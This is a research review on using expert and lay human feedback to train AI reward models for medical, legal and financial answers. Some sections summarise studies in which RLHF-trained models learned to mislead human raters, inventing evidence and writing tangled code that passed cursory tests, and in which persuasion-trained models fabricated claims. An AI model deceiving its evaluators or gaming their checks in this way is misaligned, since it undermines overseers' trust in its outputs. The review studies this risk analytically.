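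In both medicine and finance, untrained people slightly favoured the better advice, but much too weakly for their ratings to be reliable on any single answer. None of these studies trained a model on the ratings. The most direct test, which no published study appears to have run, would have experts and non-experts label the same pairs of answers. Researchers would fit a separate reward model to each set of labels and use each one to train a copy of the same chatbot. Different experts, with access to reference works, would then grade both copies' answers without knowing which copy they came from.

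### How training can widen the gap

Training moves a chatbot towards whatever its raters rewarded, so a weak preference for the wrong quality can have a large effect. If training works perfectly, the strength of the drift penalty, β, determines where the chatbot ends up:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(reward/β)

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's answers to one type of question are correct. Correct answers often need qualifications, so only a fifth of them sound confident, compared with half of the wrong ones. Raters who cannot check the facts give 1.5 points for confidence and nothing for correctness. With β at 0.5, training on these ratings multiplies the probability of each confident answer, relative to the other answers, by e³, or about 20.

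| | Before training | Trained on raters who reward only confidence | Trained on raters who also give 1.5 points for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 32% | 90% | 84% |
| Correct answers | 60% | 41% | 93% |

The raters in the middle column preferred confident answers, and accuracy fell only because wrong answers happened to sound confident more often. If a third of the correct answers and a third of the wrong ones had sounded confident, accuracy would have stayed at 60% while approval rose sharply. If correct answers had sounded confident more often, training on confidence would have improved accuracy. The effect of non-expert labels therefore depends on how closely the qualities non-experts can judge correlate with the ones they can't. The financial advisers give some reason for concern, because the extroverted one used more positive language and tended to overlook serious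 drawbacks, while some participants found the conscientious one less confident.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect by training small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. RLHF raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly improved. For the story questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model made for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one fitted to ordinary users' preferences. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and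 wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests people tried.

For a while this was the standard evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then found serious faults in the code, which they described in a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fewer than 500 before they reached the model, which left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The model could not learn to answer correctly under these conditions, because it lacked most of the text and the reward models, which did not see the stories at all, could not identify correct answers.

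Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three set-ups, the story task with the general reward model. They restored the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human part of the study or retrain the programming model, even though they found that about 30% of the programming problems had lost text too. The original percentages are therefore poor estimates of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. Chandna and colleagues still accept the risk, and say it has already appeared in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

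The repaired experiment also supports using cheaper raters. Its reward model was fitted to general human preferences, yet it moved the language model towards correct answers once it was given the story. Access to the relevant information mattered more than special training in reading. Similarly, a drug-interaction checker can make up for what a crowd worker doesn't know about warfarin. Wen and colleagues did not compare more and less capable evaluators, so neither paper shows how much an expert would have added.

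*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tested the incentive to persuade on its own by rewarding two small Qwen models only for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. On a set of cases named after the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, the number of invented claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps with a stubborn listener. At that point, false information appeared in 73% of conversations with a neutral listener and nearly all of those with a stubborn one. Ordinary RLHF does not reward persuasion alone, so it should produce less fabrication than this. But the difference between the listeners is a reason not to replace experts with raters who have merely been told to be sceptical, since a listener who resists but cannot check claims may lead the model to invent more.

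Experts can at least catch invented claims. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined how people and language models persuade others, including when they argue for a wrong answer. False statements appeared in 51% of the AI persuaders' conversations and 49% of the human ones. Persuaders relied solely on technically true but misleading statements in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. That is fortunate, because the judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category (kappa = 0.36). Someone who knows pharmacology can confidently mark a false claim about warfarin, but may disagree with a colleague about a true one that leaves the wrong impression.

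### What users judge better than experts

Non-experts can judge some parts of an answer as well as experts can. Crowdsourcing research from the late 2000s found that the average of a few non-experts' labels could match an expert's on simple language tasks, such as rating the emotion in a headline, where any fluent reader has the relevant knowledge. Similarly, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic hoped in its early RLHF work that varied data and "the 'wisdom of the crowd'" would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

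Experts can also overlook a lack of clarity that ordinary readers notice. The public found the HealthTap doctors' answers harder to understand than GPT-3's, with some reason, since at least one was full of typing errors. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), experts gave doctors' written answers a perfect 5.0 on all three measures, while patients gave them between 2.1 and 2.5. The experts' scores did not vary at all, which suggests that the doctors' answers served as the benchmark, so the size of the gap is not very informative. The patients' low scores still matter, because a correct answer about warfarin doesn't help a patient who can't tell from it whether to take the ibuprofen.

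A more accurate answer can be harder to understand. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' replies to patients' questions. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand. Laypeople trusted Google's Gemini more when physicians considered its answers more accurate. With so few raters, neither pattern is firm, but they show why a single overall preference is a poor label for training a reward model. It doesn't record whether the rater chose an answer for its accuracy or its clarity.

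Readers' ratings of completeness can also reflect a general impression rather than actual completeness. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), 99 people compared pairs of articles about health claims. They favoured the AI-written article for including the necessary information in 62% of comparisons, and for being persuasive in almost exactly the same share. Readers can tell whether an article answered their questions, but not whether it omitted a risk they had never heard of.

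Goals are more complicated. Only the investor can say whether a steady income matters more than growth, and only the patient can say whether a treatment is worth its side effects, but putting those wishes into technical terms takes some training. Some participants in the financial experiment confused growth stocks with value stocks, and the AI advisers did not reliably correct them. For the investor who liked risk, the AI advisers recovered 53% of the preferences in the story, while a human adviser recovered 89%.

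### Matching the rater to the question

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* separates three roles for raters. A rater may apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to read, provide evidence about a fact, or have the authority to decide a matter because it concerns people like them. Expertise matters most when a rater provides evidence. Medical expertise gives a doctor no special authority over how much pain a patient should accept for a longer life.

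In DeepMind's early work, researchers asked ordinary raters whether a chatbot had broken rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Most adults can recognise financial advice, but they may be unable to judge whether it is suitable.

| What the rater must judge | Suitable rater |
|---|---|
| Whether a dose, statute or financial claim is correct | An expert, or a careful non-expert if a reliable reference settles it |
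| Whether the answer omits a serious risk | An expert |
| Whether the question rests on a false assumption | An expert |
| How urgently the person needs help | An expert |
| Whether the answer breaks a plain rule | Any careful reader |
| Whether the answer is clear and its tone acceptable | The people who will use it |
| Whether the advice fits the person's goals | The user for the goals, an expert for whether the advice serves them |

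It is most useful to ask experts and users separate questions. Experts can first reject answers that are wrong or unsafe, much like the safety veto in *ProMedical*, and users can then choose among the rest.

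## How is doctors' judgement used to train medical models?

*ProMedical* (Geng et al.) reports that a doctor needs about 30 minutes to compare two medical answers carefully. At that speed, comparing 50,000 pairs once would take one doctor 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Developers have therefore looked for ways to apply a small amount of medical judgement to a large number of answers. Doctors can choose between answers, help write a rubric that a machine applies, or mark the steps in a model's reasoning.

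### Choosing the better answer

The simplest method is to collect pairwise preferences. In *Med-RewardBench*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three general practitioners 1,026 questions about medical images, each with two AI answers. The doctors chose the better answer for accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity and responsiveness, and then overall.

A developer could fit a reward model to these choices, but Ding and colleagues mainly used them to test whether existing models could judge in the doctors' place. Open models with up to 13 billion parameters matched the doctors' choices 51% to 65% of the time, while guessing would match about 50%. A developer who used one of these models as the judge would have trained a chatbot largely on noise, though the models date from 2023 to 2025 and newer ones would probably do better.

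The evidence that the three doctors were reliable is weak. Ding and colleagues checked 84 uncertain cases and report that at least two doctors agreed on each one, but this is always true when three doctors choose between two options. Agreement among all three is more informative, although they would all agree a quarter of the time if they chose at random.

### How ProMedical turns criteria into preferences

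*ProMedical* also trains on preferences, but no doctor chose between the answers in its training set. Geng and colleagues began with 823,703 questions from nine public medical collections. They removed near-duplicates and had a language model discard questions that were too easy or too obscure, which left about 52,000. Three language models wrote the competing answers.

Medical professionals reviewed and corrected the rubrics that Gemini drafted. In one case, a user had written "If you are a doctor, please answer" and asked what to expect after an 83-year-old aunt's diagnosis of liver cancer. Gemini's draft made it a safety violation for the chatbot to admit to being an AI, because that broke the role the user had requested. The reviewers instead made it a violation to pretend to be a doctor, and made a professional tone an ordinary criterion. Corrected rubrics guided Gemini's later drafts,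 so this change could affect many questions.

A fixed rule turned the marks from GPT-4.1, the AI judge, into a preference between two answers. The answer with fewer safety violations won. If both had the same number, the answer with the higher proficiency score won, and bonus points for qualities such as empathy broke any remaining tie. In one comparison, a warm and accurate reply about a prenatal test lost because the chatbot claimed more than 15 years of experience reading such reports.

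| Part of *ProMedical* | Who produced it |
|---|---|
| Instructions for drafting rubrics | Medical experts |
| Rubrics for about 50,000 training questions | Gemini 3 Pro, with medical professionals correcting samples |
| Marks on the training answers | GPT-4.1, with experts checking its agreement with their own marks |
| Training preferences | A fixed rule applied to GPT-4.1's marks |
| Labels on the 795 test items | Ten licensed physicians |

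The ten physicians each had at least five years of clinical experience, in fields including internal medicine, surgery and traditional Chinese medicine. They worked independently, and when two disagreed, a third, senior physician decided. Geng and colleagues describe the pay of $4 per comparison as well above the usual rate for labelling text, but each comparison took 30 minutes, so the physicians earned about $8 an hour. Their labels were used to test the models, not to train them.

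The quality of the training preferences therefore depends heavily on GPT-4.1. It agreed with experts 93.2% of the time, but most criteria carry a weight between 0.02 and 0.05, which implies rubrics of roughly 20 to 50 criteria. Even with 20, experts would dispute more than one mark per answer on average. Geng and colleagues found that 64% of GPT-4.1's errors were good answers wrongly marked as violations and 34% were missed violations. Half of the missed violations came from misreading medical definitions. Such mistakes are likely to recur wherever the same term appears, so they would not average out.

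### Putting the criteria into the reward

The reward model in *ProMedical* takes a question, an answer and one criterion at a time as input, a method that Geng and colleagues call explicit criteria injection. If ten criteria apply to a pair of answers, the pair becomes ten training examples, each with its own preferred answer. The reward model can then learn that one answer is better on drug interactions and the other on tone.

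Geng and colleagues trained the chatbot on 10,000 further questions. The chatbot wrote eight answers to each question, the reward model scored them on the criteria, and the formula with the safety veto combined each answer's scores into a reward for GRPO.

The project's headline gains, 22.3% in overall accuracy and 21.7% in safety compliance, appear to describe its reward model rather than its chatbot. Geng and colleagues report almost exactly the same gaps, in percentage points, between untrained Qwen3-8B and the *ProMedical* reward model when both judged other models' answers. Qwen3-8B ranked pairs of answers correctly 64.30% of the time and the reward model 86.55%. On safety, the figures were 65.64% and 87.39%. The reward model clearly learned to apply the rubrics, but that doesn't guarantee a better chatbot.

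A separate experiment on the chatbot gives more direct evidence for the design. When Geng and colleagues combined all the marks into a single reward, the chatbot scored 81.5% on safety and 73.2% overall. With separate criteria and the veto, it scored 90.3% and 76.4%. Proficiency barely changed. The overall gain is small for a test of 795 items, but the safety gain is substantial. Geng and colleagues found that softer safety penalties led to very long answers, which earned enough points on other criteria to offset the penalty.

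A veto works only on violations that the reward model detects. The *ProMedical* reward model detected 86.8% of them, so the veto missed about one in eight.

### Scoring an answer about chest pain

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a simpler formula without a veto. An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

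reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall earned 0.9.

Suppose a 58-year-old man has had tight chest pain spreading to his left arm for 40 minutes, and asks a chatbot whether an antacid would help. One answer is thorough. It says he may be having a heart attack, explains who can safely chew an aspirin, and tells him not to drive. But it suggests trying the antacid first and calling an ambulance if the pain lasts another half hour. The other says only that this could be a heart attack and that he should call an ambulance now. The rubric below is invented, but its weights come from Gunjal and colleagues.

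| Criterion | Weight | Thorough answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Says it could be a heart attack | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids advising him to wait | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Tells him not to drive himself | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Explains who can take aspirin | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Is calm and easy to follow | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | **4.6 in total** | **2.7 / 4.6 = 0.59** | **3.2 / 4.6 = 0.70** |

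The safe answer scores only slightly higher than the thorough but dangerous one. Adding one more important criterion that only the thorough answer meets, such as asking about breathlessness, would put that answer ahead, at 0.64 to 0.60. Even without that criterion, training would make the dangerous answer more common if the chatbot's other answers averaged 0.50, because GRPO rewards answers that score above their group's average.

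The *ProMedical* formula handles this case better. If the advice to wait counts as a safety violation with a penalty of 1.2, calmness as a bonus worth 0.1, and the other four criteria as proficiency, the thorough answer scores 2.4/3.4 + 0.1 − 1.2 = −0.39 and the short one scores 2.0/3.4 + 0.1 = 0.69. Adding criteria could not raise the thorough answer's score above zero, because the cap on positive points is no higher than the penalty. A doctor's most valuable contribution to this rubric would be to classify advice to wait as a safety violation.

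### What rubric rewards gained

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions, using rubrics that GPT-4o wrote from reference answers. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Their best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on an AI judge's overall marks out of ten. In that version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark, instead of using the weighted sum. This avoided choosing exact weights but made the reward harder to inspect.

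In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues tested whether doctors needed to write the rubrics. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI judge's overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| AI-written rubrics, no reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

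An AI given a good reference answer wrote rubrics about as useful as the human ones. Its rubrics were worse without the reference answer. Medical knowledge still mattered, but a doctor could supply it in a reference answer, which may be easier to write than a weighted list of criteria. Copying expert answers directly scored only 20.4%, so the rubric format itself was useful.

In these results, GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards during training and marked the main test, so some of the gain may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The score also averages many criteria, so it is a poor guide to rare dangers. In another comparison, removing the pitfall criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2%, yet the chest-pain example shows how much one pitfall can matter. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the AI-written pitfalls were too vague, because predicting a model's worst mistakes often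 takes human intuition and expertise.

Rubrics can also be used alongside automatic checks. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites work in which combining checkable problems with rubric-scored questions gave better results than using either alone. In medicine, a program could check a dose calculation while the explanation is scored with a rubric.

A Google DeepMind study provides better evidence of what doctors think of the trained model. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to interview simulated patients, using an AI judge to mark each conversation against a clinical rubric. Then 32 psychiatrists played patients in 120 new conversations, half with the trained model and half with the original. Another 15 psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which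 model had produced them, and rated the trained model higher in 76.7% of the 60 matched pairs.

The model had trained against a different judge, not the psychiatrists, so learning that judge's preferences cannot easily explain the result. Interview length might explain some of it. The trained model took a median of 60 turns per interview, compared with eight for the original, which would make the transcripts easy to tell apart and leave more time for questions. The trained model was still far from safe. It recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in 46.7% of the conversations with psychiatrists. In simulated tests designed to provoke failures, it underestimated the urgency of acute risks 12.9% of the time, down from 30.5%.

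### Marking each step of the reasoning

At Alibaba, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *MedPRMBench*, a dataset for training and testing process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning. They took correct reasoning for 13,370 medical questions and had language models insert 14 kinds of error. One kind is leaving out possible diagnoses, such as listing a blocked heart artery as a possible cause of sudden chest pain but not a torn aorta or a clot in the lung. Another is missing a safety check, such as recommending a high dose of an ibuprofen-like drug for someone on warfarin.

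The reviewers were 86 physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals. One physician read each case and corrected the machine's proposed error labels. A second physician checked the corrections in 98.6% of the records and could change them. Unlike *ProMedical*, the project had no third physician to settle disputes.

Zheng and colleagues accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it. They discarded 1,600 of the 14,982 candidate cases because the corrections failed that vote. Some of those corrections were probably mistaken, but others may have fixed errors that the models could not detect, and expert labels are most useful in those cases.

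To measure reliability, two physicians independently reviewed the same 1,000 cases before any second check. They agreed on 84.7% of the steps (kappa 0.691), which is good for such a detailed task. But both started from the same machine-proposed labels and could accept them unchanged, so physicians who labelled the steps from scratch might have agreed less.

*MedPRMBench* comes closer than most projects to measuring what doctors' work adds to training. Zheng and colleagues trained the same small model with and without the physicians' review, three times each. With the review, the model caught 76.7% of wrong steps, up from 70.1%, and raised false alarms on 2.1% of fully correct chains of reasoning, down from 5.6%. Because false alarms also fell, the model was not catching more errors simply by flagging more steps. However, the test labels went through the same review, so the model may partly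 have learned the reviewers' conventions.

The model still struggled to detect omissions. In the main training run, it caught 97.5% of calculation errors but only 68.8% of missed safety checks and 53.4% of skipped prerequisites, such as not testing kidney function before a scan with contrast dye. To notice a missing test, a reader has to expect it. Keeping cases with missed safety checks in the training data raised detection of these errors by about 20 percentage points.

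Zheng and colleagues used the step scores to choose among 64 answers to each exam question, not to train a chatbot. Giving higher-scoring answers more weight in a vote raised accuracy by 0.24 to 1.10 points over a plain majority vote, but only one of the six gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Picking the single highest-scoring answer usually did worse than the plain vote. So far, the project shows that physicians can improve a checker of medical reasoning, but there is little evidence that the checker improves the final answers.

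### OpenAI's mental-health programme

Commercial developers publish less detail about how they use doctors' judgement. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5 for conversations about psychosis, mania, suicide, self-harm and emotional dependence on the chatbot. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed, from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries. They wrote ideal replies, analysed and rated the model's replies, and advised on the overall approach. OpenAI drew up detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, had outside experts review them, and used them in training and testing. OpenAI does not say how many of the clinicians' replies or ratings went into training.

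OpenAI estimates that replies falling short of its guides became 65% to 80% less common after the update. Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found a smaller improvement of 39% to 52%, depending on the subject. OpenAI's estimate compares the update with the August version of GPT-5, largely in real use, whereas the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations.

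The automated tests showed the largest improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies in the mental-health test rose from 27.3% to 92.6%, as graded by language models. OpenAI had built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the starting score was bound to be low. The clinicians' figures are a better guide to the size of the improvement, because the language models graded replies against the same policies that OpenAI was training the model to follow.

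The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies, so a reward model trained on their ratings would receive conflicting labels on a sizeable minority. That rate would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54 if they had judged half of the replies undesirable, and less if undesirable replies were rarer. OpenAI calls this level of agreement fair and acknowledges that professional opinions differ.

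### Watson for Oncology and one hospital's habits

IBM's Watson for Oncology is an older example of what can go wrong when a model learns from a small group of experts. IBM began working with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York in 2012, and the hospital's specialists taught the system which treatments to recommend by giving it their own choices as examples. This was not RLHF, because no reward model scored the system's answers, but it raised the same question of whose judgement the system learned.

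In 2018, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents about the project. The number of training cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. Most of the cases were invented patients, and a few specialists set the recommendations for each disease. The documents described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. In one example, the system suggested chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carried a warning about serious bleeding. The hospital said this example came from testing and did not involve a real patient.

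When specialists invent cases, they can easily leave out the complications that real patients have. A specialist who writes a case to illustrate lung cancer includes the facts that usually decide the treatment. A real patient may also have kidney disease, take other medicines or have incomplete records, and a system that has rarely been trained on these details may not learn that they can change the answer.

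Relying on one hospital caused a separate problem that more cases from the same specialists would not have solved. In a 2019 study in *The Oncologist*, Zhou and colleagues compared Watson's recommendations with doctors' decisions in China. They matched in 96% of ovarian cancer cases but only 12% of stomach cancer cases, partly because Chinese doctors used drugs and combinations that were not standard in the United States. The mismatch does not show which side was right, but it does show that the system had learned an American hospital's way of practising along with its medical knowledge.

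Expert labels reflect such habits because doctors train together, follow local guidelines and prescribe what their patients can obtain. Doctors from one hospital may agree closely for the same reasons, so high reliability can hide the problem. All 86 *MedPRMBench* physicians worked in top-tier Chinese hospitals, while the Google DeepMind study used US psychiatric guidelines. OpenAI's network is much broader, but if its clinicians' standards differ by country, a single reward would blur the differences or favour the largest group. A developer can at least record where each expert practises and have doctors from elsewhere test the model.

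Habits can also enter through a single reference answer. In one example from Gunjal and colleagues, the rubric requires the chatbot to recommend about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over four hours for a patient with dangerously acidic blood. Another doctor might defend a different dose, but a chatbot that recommended it would fail an essential criterion.

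## What counts as expert feedback in law and in financial advice?

The law differs from place to place, whereas cancer is the same disease in New York and Shanghai, even if doctors there may choose different drugs. A lawyer who labels a chatbot's answer therefore has to know whose law applies before judging anything else. In finance, the right advice depends on the client, and an investment's later performance is weak evidence of whether recommending it was sensible.

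### What makes a legal answer hard to judge

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a collection of legal and financial tasks from the data company Scale AI, includes a case from New Hampshire. A police officer searched a house without a warrant. The owner filmed him on a smartphone, and the officer arrested the owner in his driveway. Because the video had sound, the owner now faces a felony wiretapping charge, and his lawyer asks for the best defence before trial.

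The answer to a legal question depends on the jurisdiction, the place or court whose law applies. New Hampshire's wiretapping statute differs from neighbouring Massachusetts's in its scope and in the state of mind it requires. A chatbot that applied the Massachusetts rule to a New Hampshire case could still sound competent, so a rater would need to know the difference to catch the mistake.

The authorities must also be the best current ones, and experts can make mistakes here too. The rubric for this task gives ten points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a 2011 decision in a Massachusetts case by the federal appeals court that also covers New Hampshire. In 2014, the same court decided *Gericke v. Begin*, which arose after New Hampshire police charged a woman under the state's wiretapping law for trying to film a traffic stop. The rubric has no criterion for this closer and more recent case,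 so a grader who followed it literally would withhold the ten points from an answer that cited only *Gericke*.

Some authorities stop being law. In 2016, the US Department of Labor issued a rule requiring advisers on retirement accounts to put their clients' interests first, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018. A reference answer that relied on the rule would have gone out of date within two years.

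Citations must refer to real sources, and a chatbot cannot be trusted to ensure that they do. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Anyone with access to a legal database can catch an invented case, but it takes more skill to tell whether a real source supports the claim. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Australian state of Victoria, where a court may excuse a potential juror who cannot be impartial. A chatbot would be wrong to cite this rule as proof that a judge must excuse any juror who knows the accused, even though the rule is real.

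A correct statement of the law is of little use if the lawyer raises it in the wrong court or after the deadline. Procedure can also decide a case by itself. In the New Hampshire task, an answer earns nine points for arguing that the court should dismiss the charge if the indictment does not allege that the owner knowingly broke the wiretapping law. A non-expert thinking about whether people may film the police could easily miss that argument, because it concerns a defect in the indictment.

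Sometimes the best answer is that the available material does not settle the question. Franzone and colleagues tested whether four language models could recognize this by removing the passage needed to answer each question. The models correctly declined to answer 95% of the time when the remaining passages were random, but only about 74% of the time when a search tool had picked passages on similar subjects. A rater can make the same mistake, because a passage on the right subject can look like support for an answer it does not contain.

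### How PRBench turns professional judgement into criteria

Scale AI recruited 182 professionals to write PRBench. Those who worked on law held a JD (the standard US law degree) or a foreign equivalent. Those who worked on finance had a master's degree, a CFA charter (a qualification for investment professionals) or at least six years' experience. They wrote 1,100 tasks, 500 in law and 600 in finance, based on their own work or on questions from clients. The tasks cover 114 countries and dependencies and 47 US states and territories. About 30% are conversations with several turns.

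Each task's author also wrote 10 to 30 criteria for marking the final answer, for a total of 19,356. Each criterion is a statement that is true or false of the answer. For example, the New Hampshire rubric includes "The response mentions State v. Gerring" and deducts points if that is true. Authors first chose one of six levels for each criterion, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then a whole-number weight within that level. Weights run from −10 to +10, excluding zero. A second expert reviewed and edited each task.

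The score for an answer is:

score = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights

Meeting a criterion with a negative weight lowers the score. In the New Hampshire task, the positive weights add up to roughly 150 points and the worst kind of error deducts 10, only about 7% of the maximum. A thorough answer can therefore contain a disastrous mistake and still score well, as in the chest-pain example. PRBench has no equivalent of *ProMedical*'s safety veto.

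The New Hampshire rubric also depends heavily on who wrote it. PRBench told authors not to repeat criteria, but four criteria in this task reward versions of the point that the officer could not expect his words to be private. An answer that says this about both the house and the driveway can earn more than 30 points for it. The author also rated it critically detrimental to mention defences such as suppressing evidence. Another defence lawyer might disagree, since an unlawful search is a common reason for asking a court to exclude evidence.

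Akyürek and colleagues designed PRBench to test models, but researchers now train on it as well. *RAR^2* (2026) used 550 of the tasks for training and the other 550 for testing. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) used a version of the score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, as the reward in GRPO. The rescaling keeps answers to the same question in the same order, so it does not increase the penalty for serious errors relative to other faults.

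The finance half of PRBench covers much more than personal advice. The user is an expert in 74% of its tasks, compared with 53% in law. One published example is about how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock without being forced to sell. A model could do well on such questions and still give a family poor advice about savings.

### Two measures of expert agreement

PRBench reports two measures of agreement between experts. In the first, experts who had not written the tasks judged whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, and they approved 93.9% of the criteria. In the second, two experts judged whether answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks met each criterion, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.589.

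Two lawyers can agree that an answer should say the charge will probably fail, but disagree about whether "you have strong grounds to seek dismissal" meets that requirement. The 93.9% figure shows that experts rarely objected to the standard itself. A reward model learns from the marks experts gave when they applied the standard, and the kappa measures how consistent those marks were.

The two figures are also on different scales. The 93.9% is an approval rate with no correction for chance, and converting it to kappa would make no sense. Whoever writes a criterion has in effect approved it, so one of the two raters approves everything. If the other approves 93.9%, chance alone would produce 93.9% agreement, and kappa would be zero however good the criteria were. An approval rate of 93.9% means that reviewers objected to about one criterion per task.

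Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, reports that two experts marking answers had a raw agreement rate of 79.6%. This is consistent with a kappa of 0.589 if chance agreement was about 50%. At that rate, two experts would disagree on three or four of the 16 or 17 criteria in a typical rubric for each answer.

Neither figure shows whether a second expert would have written the same rubric. A reviewer could reasonably approve the criterion about *Glik* without noticing that *Gericke* was missing, because reviewers were asked whether each criterion was sound. The figures also don't test the weights directly. To measure either, researchers would have to ask two experts to separately write rubrics for the same task and see how often the two rubrics gave the higher score to different answers.

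Disagreement matters most when two answers differ in only one respect. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) used PRBench's criteria to create flawed answers and tested whether language models could reject them. Models easily rejected answers with several obvious violations but struggled with those that had a single subtle one. The gap was widest in law, where an answer can look professional but get one exception wrong.

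The model scores in the original paper are out of date. In November 2025, the best scores were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law on all the tasks, and 0.39 and 0.37 on the harder half. By early December 2026, the best legal score on Scale Labs' leaderboard was 0.61, by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Scale Labs reports that the same model led in finance in October, with 0.60.

Newer models do not always score higher. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.43 in law, below the 0.49 that GPT-5, from the previous year, scored. One possible reason is that shorter answers meet fewer criteria, whether or not the advice is worse. Developers can also train on the tasks, which are public, so Akyürek and colleagues kept a private set to check for this.

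### A reward model for legal answers

Franzone and colleagues built a reward model to assess whether a legal answer relies properly on the documents supplied with the question. They began with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria. Each question came with a reference answer and a supporting passage from a guide called the Criminal Charge Book.

For each question, they assembled six sets of passages. Three sets contained the supporting passage among nine others, and three left it out. Four language models answered every question from each set, which produced 2,400 answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, then labelled each answer for four qualities:

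- answer behaviour, meaning whether the model answered or declined
- faithfulness, meaning whether the passages support the answer
- correctness, judged against the reference answer
- completeness, meaning whether the answer includes any essential condition or exception

A fixed rule turned the labels into pairwise preferences. If the supporting passage was present, the rule compared two answers on these qualities in the order listed and preferred the one that did better on the first quality where they differed. If the passage was missing, the rule considered only whether each answer declined, and preferred one that did over one that did not. Franzone and colleagues discarded ties, which left 1,220 of 3,600 pairs.

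| What decided the preference | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answering when the supporting passage was present | 610 | 50% |
| Declining when it was missing | 347 | 28% |
| Faithfulness | 169 | 14% |
| Correctness | 56 | 5% |
| Completeness | 38 | 3% |

A lawyer might object to this order. When the passage is present, any attempt to answer ranks above a refusal, even if the attempt is wrong, and about a fifth of the attempts had at least one flaw. A client who gets the wrong deadline for an appeal may be worse off than one who gets no answer. The order also puts faithfulness before correctness, so if a passage were out of date, an answer that repeated it would rank above a correct answer that the passage did not support.

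Before training on these preferences, Ministral-8B, a small open model, picked the preferred answer 59.3% of the time on the project's own test, against 50% for guessing. The best version, trained with DPO on the legal pairs and a general set of pairs about using documents, reached 84.9%. Franzone and colleagues then used the probability this version gave to each answer as the reward.

Refusals were about a tenth as long as substantive answers, so a model could learn to recognise short texts without learning when to decline. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points with the original legal pairs alone, and by 22.5 points after the researchers rewrote refusals and rejected answers to bring the lengths closer. The test pairs appear to have been rewritten in the same way, so the model may partly have learned to recognise the style of the rewritten text.

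The gain also comes mostly from learning when to answer. Of the 280 pairs behind the 84.9% figure, only about seven depended on correctness. Results on US law are similar. On 500 yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%, largely because the original model had answered yes to almost every question. On 117 bar exam questions, which require more legal reasoning, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two larger Qwen models gained less than three points on either test.

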